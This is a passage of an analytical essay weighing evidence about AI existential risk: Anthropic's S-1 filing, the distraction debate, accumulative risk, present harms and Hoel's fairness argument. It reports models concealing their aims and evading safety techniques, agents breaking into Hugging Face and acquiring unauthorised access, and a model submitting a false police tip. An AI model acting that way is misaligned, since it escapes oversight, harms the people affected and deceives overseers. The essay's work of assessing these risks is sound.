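The section's page count doesn't measure how likely extinction is, because a company with this many ordinary problems and disputes would need a lot of pages even if its product were harmless. Much of the section covers risks such as losing key staff, running short of computing and relying on a few large customers. It also covers local opposition to data centres and, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, a legal fight with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude.

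The famous sentence about existential risk is also more cautious than the headlines suggest. As quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised", inside and outside the company, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. That is true whether or not the concerns are justified. Any careful lawyer would include the sentence, because shareholders who lost money after an AI disaster could otherwise complain that they hadn't been warned. Its presence is therefore about equally likely whether or not AI threatens extinction (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so it is very weak evidence of that threat.

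The marketing is easier to find in the founders' letter to shareholders. They write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good" and present Anthropic as the company that will help the world avoid the dangers. People Matters says this combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. It appeals to business customers who want powerful AI from a supplier that seems careful.

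Other passages are harder to explain as advertising, because a company whose reputation depends on safety has little to gain by telling customers that it may be losing the ability to check its products. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". It also says the models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to detect misalignment.

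The problems these admissions describe share a cause with the catastrophe people fear, since a model that hides its aims from testers would also be harder to correct later. Outsiders can at least partly check the admissions by testing the models. The admissions are still much better evidence than the sentence about humanity, though lawyers may have exaggerated them for legal protection.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

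Critics often combine the complaint about marketing with another, that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it, quotes the editors' demand that people stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues turn the complaint into an explicit argument:

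1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, it leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

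For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, because it impressed investors and worried other people. Executives were also influential in policy debates long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

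Companies don't always steer the conversation towards the future, either. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the pictures unacceptable. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto didn't settle the question, because California passed a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, the following year. But concern about catastrophe had not prevented the earlier deepfake laws.

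Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A laboratory might have to choose between removing bias from its training data and doing work that would matter only for much more capable systems. Their evidence is also limited to examples, most of them from 2023 and 2024. It shows that some work on present harms went on despite talk of extinction, but it doesn't rule out that legislators would have done more without such talk.

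In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and reading about catastrophe didn't remove that concern. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's announcement that public discussion of the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

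This is good evidence against the claim that apocalyptic headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. But a person answering a survey can easily worry about two things at once, while a parliamentary committee has limited time. A fair test of whether talk of extinction distracts legislators from present harms would compare what they did before and after the subject came up.

Campaigners have found that extinction doesn't hold people's attention very well, so it is unlikely to distract them from subjects they already care about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the story involves them. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

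The distraction argument is about where attention should go. Warnings of catastrophe can draw attention away from present harms that badly need it, but that doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is.

### How small harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks present harms could lead to extinction, though people on both sides of the distraction argument usually treat the two as separate problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence taking over, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

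Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Criminals can break into household devices, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI trading systems have made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments can't restore order because nobody trusts official information. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

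The disaster in this scenario comes from how the harms interact. A blackout is more dangerous if people don't believe what the government tells them, and a market crash is worse if millions of people are already out of work. No single AI system involved seeks power or is especially intelligent. The scenario also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which society can stay rich and orderly while people lose their influence over it.

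The main reason for doubt is that societies also repair themselves. Banks improve their security after a fraud, and voters replace governments that fail. Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh responds to this historical objection by arguing that the modern world is much more closely connected than any earlier one. She cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

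The pandemic supports only part of her reply. It shows how quickly a shock can spread, but the connections that spread it also helped scientists share the virus's genetic sequence and develop vaccines within a year. Most economies recovered. A terrible collapse becomes permanent only if something also prevents the survivors from ever rebuilding, and Kasirzadeh's scenario stops at the point where this becomes possible.

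Her hypothesis allows for repair, as long as it is too slow to prevent collapse. For example, a society might collapse once it has 100 units of unrepaired damage, with AI adding 5 units every year. If people repair 10% of the existing damage each year, the total never rises above 50, because at that level they repair 5 units a year. If they repair only 4%, the total passes 100 after about 40 years. A sudden shock of 30 units would never destroy the first society, but could destroy the second if it came after about 20 years.

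AI does the same amount of harm in both societies, so the existence of present harms doesn't show which one we live in. We would need to know whether the harms are accumulating, and especially whether they are damaging the institutions that repair harm, such as courts, newspapers and elections. Kasirzadeh accepts that these interactions are hard to predict and proposes monitoring them in the way financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Until someone does this, her argument is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't provide a probability.

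If she is right, many of today's harms meet the shared-cause criterion because they help cause the catastrophe. If a catastrophe would have to be decisive, most of them don't meet it.

### Three present harms

The largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. At full power all year, it would use roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Widder and Hicks reported in 2024 that plans to close American coal power stations had slowed by 40%, with politicians and lobbyists citing the need to win an "AI war". Microsoft's emissions were 30% higher in 2023 than in 2020.

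Electricity demand is weakly linked to loss of control, because it comes from computing, which helps to make models more capable. But a data centre uses power whether it is training a dangerous model or making cartoons for millions of people. If engineers halved the electricity each calculation needed, the bill would fall and the models would be just as dangerous. Treating the industry's spending and its electricity use as separate evidence would also count the same data centres twice. The pollution is hardly a sign that AI is escaping human control, but it matters for its own sake and, on the accumulative hypothesis, could add to the strain on society.

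Young workers may already be losing jobs to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. If AI is the reason, it is because AI can do beginners' work more cheaply, and that same ability would drive gradual disempowerment. In that scenario, young people stop training for professions that AI is about to enter, so we would expect a shortage of first jobs to be one of the earliest signs.

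We would also expect this gap if AI never got much further. A model that can draft a junior lawyer's memo may never be able to run a law firm, and employers may just need time to redesign jobs for beginners. Some of the gap could have other causes, such as software companies hiring less after taking on too many people during the pandemic. The study's title indicates that the losses have not spread to workers in general. I count the 19% as modest evidence for disempowerment, and it would be much stronger evidence if the gap reached experienced workers and kept growing. It is very little evidence about loss of control, because a system can do office work well without resisting correction.

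An agent that exceeds its instructions is different, even if it does little damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because training had rewarded them for getting results and had not made them respect the limits of the task. Carlsmith's argument starts from that flaw. Better security can stop a particular break-in, but the flaw will remain in later, more capable models unless developers find a way to train it out.

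How much a harmful incident tells us about the risk of catastrophe depends on what caused it. ABC News reports that, according to Philadelphia police officials, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. If a person told the model to do it, this was a small case of misuse. If nobody did, it was a small case of misalignment, and more worrying than its consequences suggest. If the model confused a real case with a fictional one, the incident is evidence of unreliability, which might make catastrophe less likely because an unreliable model is less able to carry out a plan.

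The size of a harm is therefore a bad guide to how much it should change our estimate of the risk of catastrophe. An agent that lies to one person for its own purposes can change that estimate considerably, even though pollution from a data centre can affect a whole region and barely change it.

### A bad trade

In July 2024, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel complained that the public was getting a terrible deal by taking on AI's dangers for so little economic benefit. *The Economist* had just found no sign of AI in national productivity figures, and shares in the companies that Goldman Sachs expected to gain most from using AI had done no better than the wider market. Hoel suggested a reason, which he calls the supply paradox of AI. Models learn best where data is plentiful, but things that people produce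 in large quantities, such as internet commentary, usually aren't worth much.

Yet he thought the danger was real, though not immediate. Humans dominate the planet because we are its most intelligent species, so it must be risky in the long run to create something equally intelligent. He quoted a saying he had heard, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." The longer AI goes without making people better off, the more it looks as if they have accepted this risk for almost nothing.

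Some of Hoel's facts are now out of date. Businesses pay far more for AI than they did in 2024, though most still can't find the benefit in their earnings. Hoel wrote that AI systems didn't seem to seek power, and that capable agents, which nobody had yet built, would be the most fundamental test of whether intelligence leads to power-seeking. The agents of 2026 have begun to provide that test, and on several occasions they acquired access and resources nobody had given them. By his own standard, the danger should look somewhat greater now than it did when he wrote.

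Hoel's complaint is about fairness. He doesn't claim that weak growth makes extinction more likely. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe along with Anthropic's shareholders, but she has no share in the profits and nobody asked for her consent. She has a reasonable objection even if the risk is only one in a thousand. Paying her some of the profits or giving her a say in what companies build might answer part of it.

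If AI cured cancer next year, many people would accept a risk that they now resent, because they would be getting much more in return. The cure would not change the chance that a later system escapes human control, unless it came from a model that people had also learned to control.
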